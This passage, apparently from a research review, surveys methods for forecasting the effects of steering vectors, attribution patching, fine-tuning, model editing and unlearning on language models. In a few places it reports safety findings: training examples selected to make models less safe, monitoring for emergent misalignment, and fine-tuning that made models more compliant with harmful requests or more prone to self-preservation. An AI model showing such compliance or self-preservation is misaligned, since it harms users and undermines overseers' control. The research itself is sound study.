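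GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. On a sample of 600 answers, its labels agreed well with human ones (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). Fan and colleagues excluded prompt-concept pairs whose unsteered answer already counted as a success.

Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures average over every coefficient in the grid, so the share of concepts that can be steered at some coefficient could be higher. If steering worked for every concept at 9 of the 45 coefficients, the success rate would be 20%.

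As the coefficient rose, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering steadily more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The range of coefficients that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. Prompts also made a difference, but a smaller one.

Surface concepts had the lowest success rates, at 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for the other two groups. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface properties less well. The labeling criteria may also be stricter for these concepts. For example, an answer with four bullet points fails a test for exactly three, while a single passing reference to music is enough to pass "mentions music".

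### How SteerBoost predicts the outcome

SteerBoost, their predictor, works in four steps:

1. The steered model writes the first six tokens of its answer.
2. The unsteered model reads the prompt and those same six tokens in one forward pass. Both runs now contain identical text, so any difference between their activations comes from the steering vector.
3. A program compares the two sets of activations at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 and at seven layers, from the steering layer to 15 layers later. It records how long the difference is, how closely the difference and the steered activation each align with the steering vector, and how similar the steered and unsteered activations are. It also records how some of these values change after the first token.
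4. A classifier made of many small decision trees takes these numbers, along with the coefficient and the length of the vector, and predicts one of the three labels.

In the toy example from the beginning, steering moved the activation from (3, 1) to (6, 5). The difference, (3, 4), points along v = (0.6, 0.8), so its cosine similarity to v is 1. Suppose that at a later layer the unsteered activation is (4, 2) and the steered one is (8, 2). The difference there is (4, 0), and its cosine similarity to v is only 0.6. The later layers have rotated the difference away from v, which no measurement at the steering layer could have detected.

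Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on 120 of the concepts and tested it on new prompts for those concepts and on the 30 held-out concepts. They scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that label that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of that label that the classifier finds). A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same label scores at most 1/3.

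| Model and type of vector | Familiar concepts: coefficient and vector length only | Familiar concepts: full SteerBoost | New concepts: coefficient and vector length only | New concepts: full SteerBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference of means | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, difference of means | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
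| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, probe | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

SteerBoost was best at recognising over-steering, finding 87% to 93% of cases. Its most common error with successful attempts was calling 20% to 37% of them under-steered. This error matters most to someone looking for a coefficient that works. The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the classifier's feature importance on difference-of-means vectors, so an even shorter trial might do nearly as well.

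### Does the trial add anything to the concept and the coefficient?

The columns for coefficient and vector length describe a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. For familiar concepts, it is effectively a baseline given the concept and the coefficient, because each concept's vector has its own length, which the decision trees can use almost as an identifier. They can then learn, for example, that the vector of length 14.2 usually works at coefficients between 3 and 5.

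SteerBoost beat this baseline by 8 to 13 points (hundredths of macro-F1) on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama it beat the baseline by less than 2 points with difference-of-means vectors and trailed it by 2.5 with probe vectors. A researcher who already has hundreds of labelled answers for a concept on Llama would therefore learn almost nothing from the trial.

For new concepts, the label identifying the concept is useless, so the baseline can use only the steering strength. SteerBoost beat it by 8 to 17 points on all three models. This is the best evidence that the early activations contain information about the outcome. A classifier restricted to comparisons of steered and unsteered activations did slightly better than the full version on new concepts in four of the six cases. The restricted classifier still has some information about strength, because its inputs include the length of the difference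 at the steering layer, and that difference is exactly α times the vector.

The trial also produces six tokens of text, and some over-steered answers may already be gibberish by then, but Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier that reads only those tokens would do as well. They did test linear classifiers that read a single steered activation. With the best token and layer, these were competitive with SteerBoost on familiar concepts but lost roughly 9 to 13 points on new ones. SteerBoost lost 7 to 12 points with difference-of-means vectors and 3 to 6 with probe vectors, so it clearly generalises better only with probe vectors.

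There is no independent test yet. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* was meant to use SteerBoost's geometric features as a baseline but never scored them, because its experiments didn't produce a success label for each attempt.

SteerBoost's scores can't be ranked against those of most static diagnostics, because the methods predict different outcomes. SteerBoost predicts the label of a single attempt, Khan and colleagues predict the smallest coefficient that raises refusals, and Duan predicts side effects. The scores also use different metrics, so a macro-F1 of 0.7 can't be compared with a rank correlation of −0.5.

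Forecasts with and without a trial can only be compared fairly within one study. In Khan and colleagues' study, a weak trial at α = 1 did no better than decoder crowding, but it may have measured little more than the slope at zero. SteerBoost's trial uses the same coefficient whose outcome it predicts. That could explain why its trial was more useful, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

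### Searching for a coefficient

To find a coefficient that worked for a given prompt and concept, Fan and colleagues ran the six-token trial at all 45 coefficients and ranked them by predicted chance of success. They then generated full answers in that order until one succeeded or they reached a limit on attempts. With difference-of-means vectors and a limit of 20, this found a working coefficient for about 98% as many prompt-concept pairs as generating full answers at all 45 did. It generated about 11% as many tokens as that full search, and about 40% as many as trying coefficients in ascending order until one worked.

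These savings don't include the GPU time needed to generate the training data, which took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs, or more than 22 GPU-days, for each combination of model and vector type. Fan and colleagues don't show that a predictor trained on one model works on another, so the predictor saves GPU time overall only for someone who will steer the same model towards many concepts.

The methods compared with SteerBoost were also weaker than they could have been. One reused the coefficient that had worked best for the same concept on the training prompts. It succeeded much less often than SteerBoost, but it made only one attempt per prompt, while SteerBoost could make up to 20. A fairer baseline would try coefficients in order of their past success with that concept.

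For new concepts, a binary search over coefficients might be hard to beat, and it needs no training data. The search raises the coefficient after an "under-steered" label and lowers it after an "over-steered" one. If each pair goes from too weak to successful to too strong as the coefficient rises, the search needs at most six of the 45 full answers, or about 13%. The averages in ASTEER follow that order, but individual pairs may not, and some may have no coefficient that works, so the method needs testing.

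*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proposes another way to narrow the search for difference-of-means vectors. The first step is to find the largest coefficient that can be used before the model clearly degenerates, for instance before it ignores the prompt or puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. The second is to search below that limit for the coefficient that expresses the concept most strongly without raising prediction error too far. One could check for concentrated probabilities without generating full answers, and SteerBoost's high recall for over-steering suggests that this limit is the easier one to find early.

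### Estimating many interventions from one gradient

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component's activation were replaced with its activation from another prompt. It doesn't run the altered model, but researchers often combine it with a few real interventions. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect for every component, whereas actually making the replacements (activation patching) takes a forward pass for each. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, so testing each one with activation patching would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

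Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the estimate can miss important components, one of which is saturation. An attention head's weights come from a function that flattens out when one token's score is far above the others. With two tokens and a score difference of 8, the first token gets a weight of 0.9997, and the slope there is about 0.0003. If patching changes the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, but the estimate predicts a fall of only 0.003 (0.0003 × 10).

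Cancellation can also make a gradient-based estimate inaccurate. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the 0.95 reduction by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true effect.

The paper's refined method, AtP*, addresses both problems. It recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Effects that cancel often pass through different layers, so blocking the layer that carries one effect reveals the other.

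On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, both versions found the most important components with much less computation than the alternatives. Kramár and colleagues tested whether the estimates ranked components usefully, but not whether they predicted the size of each effect accurately. They assumed that researchers would then patch the highest-ranked components, which would expose false positives. They also suggested using the method to choose SAE features for steering but did not test this. Guo and colleagues later tested it with the plain gradient.

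A gradient can rank the effects of interventions well even when it estimates their sizes poorly. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, the estimates for factual recall on Gemma-2-2B had an average error of 52% for the five most important attention heads, but that task had the best overall ranking of those they report, with a Kendall's τ of 0.72. A gradient may therefore be good enough for deciding which interventions to try first.

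Accurate estimates on one model don't guarantee accurate estimates on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared effects estimated by attribution patching with measured effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the instruction in π0.5, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative.

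The estimates are particularly poor for the whole residual stream, which is also where steering vectors are added. One possible cause was layer normalisation, which nonlinearly rescales the stream before each part of a layer uses it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The estimates were no more accurate, so most of the error evidently comes from elsewhere. The errors may be smaller for steering, because adding a short vector changes the stream less than replacing all of it.

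### Using a few real interventions to correct the rest

A trial of one intervention can also improve the forecasts for others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a given prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. The method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error (measured effect minus estimate), and adds it to the estimate for every component it hasn't patched. If the errors in the sample were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30, each of those estimates would rise by 0.06. The method uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

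On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates. The correction adds the same number to every estimate, which doesn't change their order, so it is more useful for predicting the size of an effect than for choosing what to try first.

The gradient's errors for a given component also recur from prompt to prompt, so each component can have its own correction. On factual completion, such corrections cut the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%, with no further interventions on the new prompts. Using the trial measurements alone as the forecast, without the gradient, gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the corrected estimates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the correction saves more computation than it takes within a few thousand prompts. They studied attention heads and neurons,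 and nobody appears to have tried the same correction for steering vectors.

### A map from steering vectors to their effects

In an earlier paper, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used many full trials to learn to predict the effects of new steering vectors. In each trial, they generated text with and without a vector, ran an SAE on both sets of text, and subtracted the average feature activations in the unsteered text from those in the steered text. The difference, y, shows how much more or less of each feature appeared in the steered text. Steering with a feature that activates on months after a day, as in "1st of January", mostly increased features for the digits of years, which usually come next, just as the "contact" feature produced "lenses".

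They measured these effects for 50,000 vectors in Gemma-2-2B, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector of length 1, M is a matrix with one column for each of 16,384 features, and b is the part of the predicted effects that doesn't depend on the vector. Once the map is fitted, predicting a new vector's effects takes a single matrix multiplication. But fitting it takes a lot of compute. One set of measurements used 896 generated texts of 32 tokens each per vector, and at that rate 50,000 vectors would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

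The forecast applies only at a particular strength. Chalnev and colleagues scaled each vector in the training data until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, so that all the vectors disturbed the model about equally. Anyone using the map on a new vector first has to run a brief trial of that vector to find the coefficient that raises the loss by the same amount.

The paper mainly uses the map in reverse, to design vectors. Its method, SAE-Targeted Steering, takes the column of M for the target feature, the direction predicted to increase that feature most, and subtracts a direction computed from b. The paper tested vectors on nine topics, multiplying a score for expressing the topic by a score for coherence and taking the best result over a range of coefficients. The designed vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for decoder directions.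 On Gemma-2-9B the averages were 0.34, 0.25 and 0.22 respectively, although difference-of-means vectors were clearly better on four of the nine topics.

These scores are only indirect evidence that the map forecasts well, because they test the vectors it produced and not its predictions for new ones. If the map predicted all the effects accurately, solving for the vector that comes closest to raising only the target feature should work well. But vectors designed this way averaged only 0.12, slightly worse than plain decoder directions. Solving for a vector can greatly magnify small errors in M, so the map may still predict large effects reasonably well. It is less likely to predict the many small side effects reliably, and a user would want to know about those too.

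*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) points out that the map doesn't depend on the target, so researchers can reuse it for any feature in the dictionary. Most later SAE-based methods instead build a vector for each task from examples. One of them, FGAA, uses examples to choose the target features and a map of this kind to find the vector.

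## Can the effects of fine-tuning and model editing be forecast?

A failed fine-tuning run uses compute and produces a model that someone must evaluate and perhaps discard, while a failed steering attempt leaves the original model unchanged. Fine-tuning is also harder to forecast. A researcher who steers a model chooses the exact direction, but one who fine-tunes it chooses only the training data, and the optimiser determines how the model changes. A forecast must therefore predict both which internal changes the data will cause and how those changes will affect the model's behaviour.

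### Predicting which features fine-tuning will change

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed the SAE-based transferability score (STS), which forecasts how much fine-tuning on one kind of data will change a model's accuracy in other subjects.

The first step relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Since this often affects behaviour in much the same way as fine-tuning, it might also affect the same features. The researchers run the model on training questions with and without two solved training examples in the prompt, and select the set D of 100 SAE features whose activations change most. The second step measures how strongly these features are involved in another subject. There are two versions:

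STS_act = average activation on the subject's questions, summed over D

STS_ICL = average squared change in activation when solved examples from the subject precede its questions, summed over D

Neither version uses the fine-tuned model.

The main experiments used LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with worked solutions. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 selected features were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The SAE has 28,672 features, so 100 chosen at random would usually include at most one of the 100 that changed most. However, those 100 accounted for only 25% of the total change.

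Zhang and colleagues then compared the scores with the change in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Model | STS_act | STS_ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Simpler measurements did much worse on Qwen. The similarity between activations on the training data and on each subject had a correlation of 0.11, and even comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning gave 0.61. STS_ICL also worked when the training data was code (0.77) or conversations about mental health (0.71).

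These correlations probably overstate how well the score ranks subjects, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them on only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation. Engineering also changed far more than the other subjects. Its accuracy fell by 12.0% on Llama and 9.3% on Gemma, while the next largest changes were 5.7% and 3.7%. A forecast can therefore have a high Pearson correlation just by getting engineering right. For example, across all 14 subjects, the published changes on Llama have a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with those on Gemma, but a rank correlation of only 0.18.

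STS also predicts only the size of a change in accuracy, not its direction. In these experiments, accuracy fell in nearly every subject. Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.9% even on MMLU-Pro's maths questions, although it rose from 74.7% to 81.3% on a separate maths test. Researchers can still use high scores to choose which subjects to check after fine-tuning.

The score correlated only weakly with the changes caused by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. The correlation became strong when the researchers replaced the predicted features with the ones that had actually changed. The second step therefore still worked, but the method had failed to predict which features would change.

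### Projecting training data onto a trait

A related method, from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), forecasts changes in a model's character, such as whether it will become more sycophantic. It projects training data onto trait directions, which are steering vectors of the kind discussed earlier.

The forecast compares the training answers with the answers the model would give without further training:

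projection difference = average of (h_training − h_own)·v

h_training is the average activation over a training answer, h_own is the same average for the model's own answer to that prompt, and v is the trait direction. For example, if h_training is (4, 3), h_own is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the projection difference is (1, 2)·(0.6, 0.8) = 2.2. Subtracting h_own matters because training on sycophantic answers shouldn't change a model much if it is already equally sycophantic.

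Generating the model's own answer to every training prompt takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activation at the last token of the prompt in place of h_own. It uses the projection onto a direction that represents compliance to find training examples that would make a model less safe. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples sharply increased the success rate of attacks on the model, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved its safety. This shows that the score separates the extremes. A simpler filter would have a language model read each example and rate its compliance. *DataShield* computes such a rating too, so the projection is worth the extra work only if it detects risks that the rating would miss.

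Other methods use the same geometry once training has started or finished. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks the model's position along directions for honesty, power-seeking and five other traits at each checkpoint, which could let someone stop a bad run early. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ranks training examples by how well their direction matches a change in behaviour that has already occurred. Changing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model reduced the behaviour. This is good evidence that the geometry of training data is related to its effects, but finding what caused a change is easier than forecasting it.

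### Forecasts without interpretability

Any forecast based on internal features should be compared with forecasts that don't need them. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found a very simple forecast of this second kind for "priming", in which a model that learns a new text starts using a word from it in unrelated contexts. For example, after learning a story in which joy is associated with the colour vermilion, a model may describe polluted water as vermilion.

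They wrote 1,320 texts with the help of a language model, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, with 110 texts per keyword. They trained a model on each text separately, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, and then measured

priming = average of P_after(keyword | test prompt) / P_before(keyword | test prompt)

where the test prompts share the keyword's theme, such as colours or foods. If the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one prompt and from 0.0001 to 0.03 on another, the priming score would be (100 + 300) / 2 = 200.

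Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text best predicted priming. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

The pattern also appeared among texts with the same keyword. A rare word's probability has more room to multiply, but that can't explain the differences between these texts, because they share the same test prompts and so have the same probabilities in the denominator.

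Sun and colleagues also tested whether the keyword's probability affects priming. They took the 48 texts that caused the most priming and rewrote them so that related words led up to the keyword, making it less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% on PaLM 2 and 50% on Gemma and Llama. Some reduction is likely when rewriting any texts chosen for their extreme effects. But on PaLM 2 the method reduced priming more than plain rewrites did, so the keyword's probability likely does have an effect.

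The reason for the relationship is unclear. Learning a surprising text requires a larger change in probability, which might also affect predictions in other contexts. As training progressed, priming and memorisation did increase together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another predictor based on an initial probability. The paper fine-tuned models on data that wasn't intended to favor any animal, and measured how much the probability of each animal fluctuated. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more (r = 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings), but the shifts had no consistent direction. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because a probability of 0.001 can't fall by more than 0.001, while a probability of 0.2 can fall much further.

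In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared many such forecasts on the same outcome. They fine-tuned models to show one of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism or claiming to be sentient, using 50 example answers for each. They then measured the change in the other 23, which they call spillover. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover.

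| Forecast | ρ |
|---|---|
| Spillover from the same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Spillover when a system prompt asks the model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average change in the measured trait after fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | about 0.35 |
| Change after fine-tuning on data that targets no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in humans | 0.32 |
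| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

The third forecast ignores which trait the training data targets, yet it does as well as the system prompt. A large part of spillover is evidently drift, a tendency of certain traits to change whatever the training is for. On Qwen3.5-9B, this drift correlated strongly with the difference between the model and its base version (ρ = 0.88 across the 24 traits), as if fine-tuning were undoing some of the earlier training. If that holds for other models, a researcher could predict much of the drift by testing both versions, without fine-tuning either. A feature-based diagnostic should beat this simple forecast before anyone credits it with predicting the effects of particular data.

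These results also raise a question about STS, which assumes that examples in a prompt change a model in much the same way as training on them. Hunter and colleagues tested this for behaviour by putting eight examples of a trait in the prompt. The resulting spillover was a good predictor of the spillover from fine-tuning for the base version of Qwen (ρ = 0.67) but a poor one for the ordinary version (ρ = 0.16). Sun and colleagues found that surprise and priming were much more weakly related when a text was put in the prompt than when the model was trained on it. Neither result contradicts the overlap found by Zhang and colleagues, who measured features rather than behaviour, but the assumption needs testing on each new kind of model and data.

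Some spillover would also be hard to catch by reading the training data. Hunter and colleagues removed or rewrote questions whose answers clearly expressed several unintended traits. Even so, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. The researchers caution that natural answers always contain subtle signs of other traits, so the data may still have been part of the cause. A projection onto trait directions might detect those signs, and this dataset would be a good test of that. The researchers ran each fine-tuning experiment only once, so some of the unexplained variation is probably noise that no method could forecast.

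### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Model editing changes a few weights to replace one fact with another. ROME, a widely used method, edits one matrix in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Its developers chose the layer using causal tracing, which tries to find where a model holds a fact. Tracing involves running the model on a prompt three times:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
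2. Random noise added to the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. The model runs with the noise again, but at one place the researcher restores the activations from the first run.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring an activation recovers. If restoring one raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.4, the effect would be (0.4 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.43.

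In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best layer to edit is one with a large tracing effect. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and used ROME to give each a false answer, trying several layers from the first to the last (the 28th). They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

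They then fitted three regressions to predict this score. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (r = −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the predictive power of layer choice probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. But tracing also did badly where there was more variation. The researchers tried four other editing tasks, three other editing methods and several measures of success. One task, "reversal", restores the answer the model gave with the noisy subject. When they fine-tuned a single layer to do this, the choice of layer explained only 6.7% of the variance, and tracing added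 nothing. The table shows ROME's result and then, for each task, a method for which tracing helped most.

| Task | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Reversal | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erase the true answer | Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
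| Strengthen the true answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Force the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Causal tracing adds only 3.2 percentage points even on the last task, which closely resembles tracing. The small gain for erasing a fact is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help someone remove it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that hold it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the logit for "Seattle", for a total of 5. An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the logit for "Rome" would still change the answer. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact but not where an edit would be effective, much as detecting a concept differs from controlling it. The researchers acknowledge that, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier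 ones, it is surprising that editing works equally well at so many layers.

Tracing did help with editing by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there. But tracing didn't help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. The study used short factual prompts and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

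### Later tests of localisation

One possible reason for the poor predictions is that tracing gives unstable results for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings of the prompt and got layers 16, 12 and 20. A measurement that depends this much on wording can't reliably identify a single layer, though three prompts about one fact don't show how common the problem is.

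*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 on LLaDA but only 0.33 on Dream, where editing kept working far past the layers that tracing had identified. The LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings because it shows that tracing effects and editing success rise and fall at similar depths, while they asked whether tracing helps predict editing success once the layer is taken into account. The Dream result fits their observation that edits can succeed in many layers that seem not to hold the fact.

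Localisation seems to help modestly when editing models that handle both images and text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by causal tracing, and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. The per-input method generalised less well than tracing on one measure (91.1% against 93.3%) and slightly better on another. The last three layers are also a weaker baseline than a fixed set of middle layers would be, given that ROME did worst at the last layer of GPT-J.

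Because tracing alone doesn't show where to edit, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines it with two tests that act on the weights, one of which transplants them between models. The layers chosen this way were important for making a model forget a person's identity without losing other knowledge. Adding these tests is a sensible response to the negative result, but it makes the method more like trying the intervention.

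### Side effects of edits

Forecasts of what else an edit will change have been more successful. There is a simple reason to expect this. Ignoring some corrections, ROME changes a matrix W to

W′ = W + u kᵀ

where k is the activation that enters the matrix for the edited fact, and u is the change that the edit is meant to write. For another fact, with activation k′, the output of the matrix changes by u (k·k′). If k·k′ is 0.8 for one fact and 0.2 for another, the edit disturbs the first four times as much at that layer. Similar activations should therefore mean larger side effects.

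Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, use this kind of similarity as a diagnostic. Their score, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' activations at the last token of each fact's subject, measured before any edit. They take the activations from the last layer that causal tracing associates with factual recall, so tracing may still help choose where to measure.

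CLaRE predicts how much editing one fact will affect another. It was tested on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five editing methods, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one for each model. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change in the unedited fact's logits or the log-probability of its answer. The baseline was GradSim, which *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) introduced. GradSim compares the gradients of two answers' probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and its correlations were 0.31 to 0.69. CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast, because it needs no backward pass.

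These are among the strongest correlations for any diagnostic, but the choice of pairs probably raised them. Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, measured after edits with one of the five methods. If most pairs in ordinary use have small side effects, they will be harder for CLaRE to rank. The test also covers a fairly direct consequence of the edit, as the formula shows. It would be more impressive to predict side effects better than a comparison of the two facts' wording does.

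A large change isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that changing one fact often requires changing others. If someone edits a person's citizenship, the language that person speaks may need to change too. CLaRE predicts how much the second fact will change, but not whether the new answer will be right. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that such related changes don't become steadily more successful as the facts' activations become more similar. Close similarity can help an edit spread, but it can also cause a conflict when the two facts need different new values.

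### Forecasting what a model can forget

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data. One measure of how hard this will be is how far the model has memorised an example, which *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines as

memorisation = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

If a model gets an example right 90% of the time when it was in the training data and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the score is 0.7. Examples with high scores tend to be unusual, and they should take more steps to unlearn. But calculating the score directly means training models without the example, which for a language model would take far more compute than trying to unlearn it. Researchers would need a good approximation to use the score as a diagnostic.

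*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) proposes a score for how hard an example is to unlearn, based on the model's internal circuits. Researchers can compute it before unlearning anything, whereas most earlier indicators, such as the number of unlearning steps an example takes, are available only afterwards. Memorisation and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest a simple baseline, which is the probability the model gives to the text before unlearning it. Researchers could test whether the circuit-based score improves on predictions made from that probability alone.

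## What would count as adequate evidence for a diagnostic?

The size of a correlation is a poor guide to whether a diagnostic works, because researchers can get a high correlation by choosing convenient cases or by measuring something that a much simpler forecast would capture just as well. A convincing test rules out both explanations and resembles the situation in which someone would use the diagnostic.

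### An outcome fixed in advance and measured reliably

Researchers should decide what counts as success, and which measurement should predict it, before they see the results. Otherwise they can report whichever combination looks best. Khan and colleagues fixed their threshold of 10 percentage points in advance, and the correlations stayed similar at 5, 15 and 20. But they had two measures of crowding and switched between them in their summary. The correlation of −0.546 for Gemma-2-9B uses neighbour density, while the −0.266 for Llama uses similarity to the nearest neighbour. They also conclude that the signal on Llama is stronger at layer 15 than at layer 23, which holds for nearest-neighbour similarity (−0.266 against −0.163) but not for neighbour density (−0.188 against −0.220).

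Random errors in the outcome weaken a correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same outcome. If reliability were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.42. Errors that depend on the steering coefficient are worse, because they can also change which features look easy to steer.

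Khan and colleagues' refusal counts had this problem. At each of eight strengths, they compared their program's labels with a judge's on 20 answers, ten of which the judge had labeled refusals. The labels matched on 60% of the answers at α = 10 and 50% at α = 20. Since the program wrongly flagged only one of the 160 answers as a refusal, it must have missed at least nine of the ten refusals at α = 20. A feature that causes refusals only at such high strengths might therefore seem never to cause them. Khan and colleagues attribute the misses to answers that had collapsed into repetition. If so, it's also doubtful whether the judge should have counted those answers as refusals.

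Multiple-choice tests don't need a grader, but they have their own errors. In the earlier experiments that Braun reviews, steering was inconsistent partly because models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data was balanced. Fan and colleagues set a better example for free-form answers. They compared their automatic labels with human labels and with labels from a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which agreed reasonably well with the automatic ones (κ = 0.74).

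### Cases chosen without regard to the outcome

Suppose a score ranks eight subjects from 1 to 8, and fine-tuning changes the model's accuracy on them by 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 3, 8 and 7 points, in that order. The Pearson correlation is 0.71. If researchers keep only the subjects with the two smallest and two largest changes, the correlation rises to 0.95, although the score is no better. Zhang and colleagues selected subjects this way when they tested their forecast of fine-tuning.

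The way features are selected can also make a test irrelevant to the diagnostic's intended use. Khan and colleagues tested only features that had passed a trial intervention, but a researcher using crowding to avoid such trials would probably face many more features that don't work.

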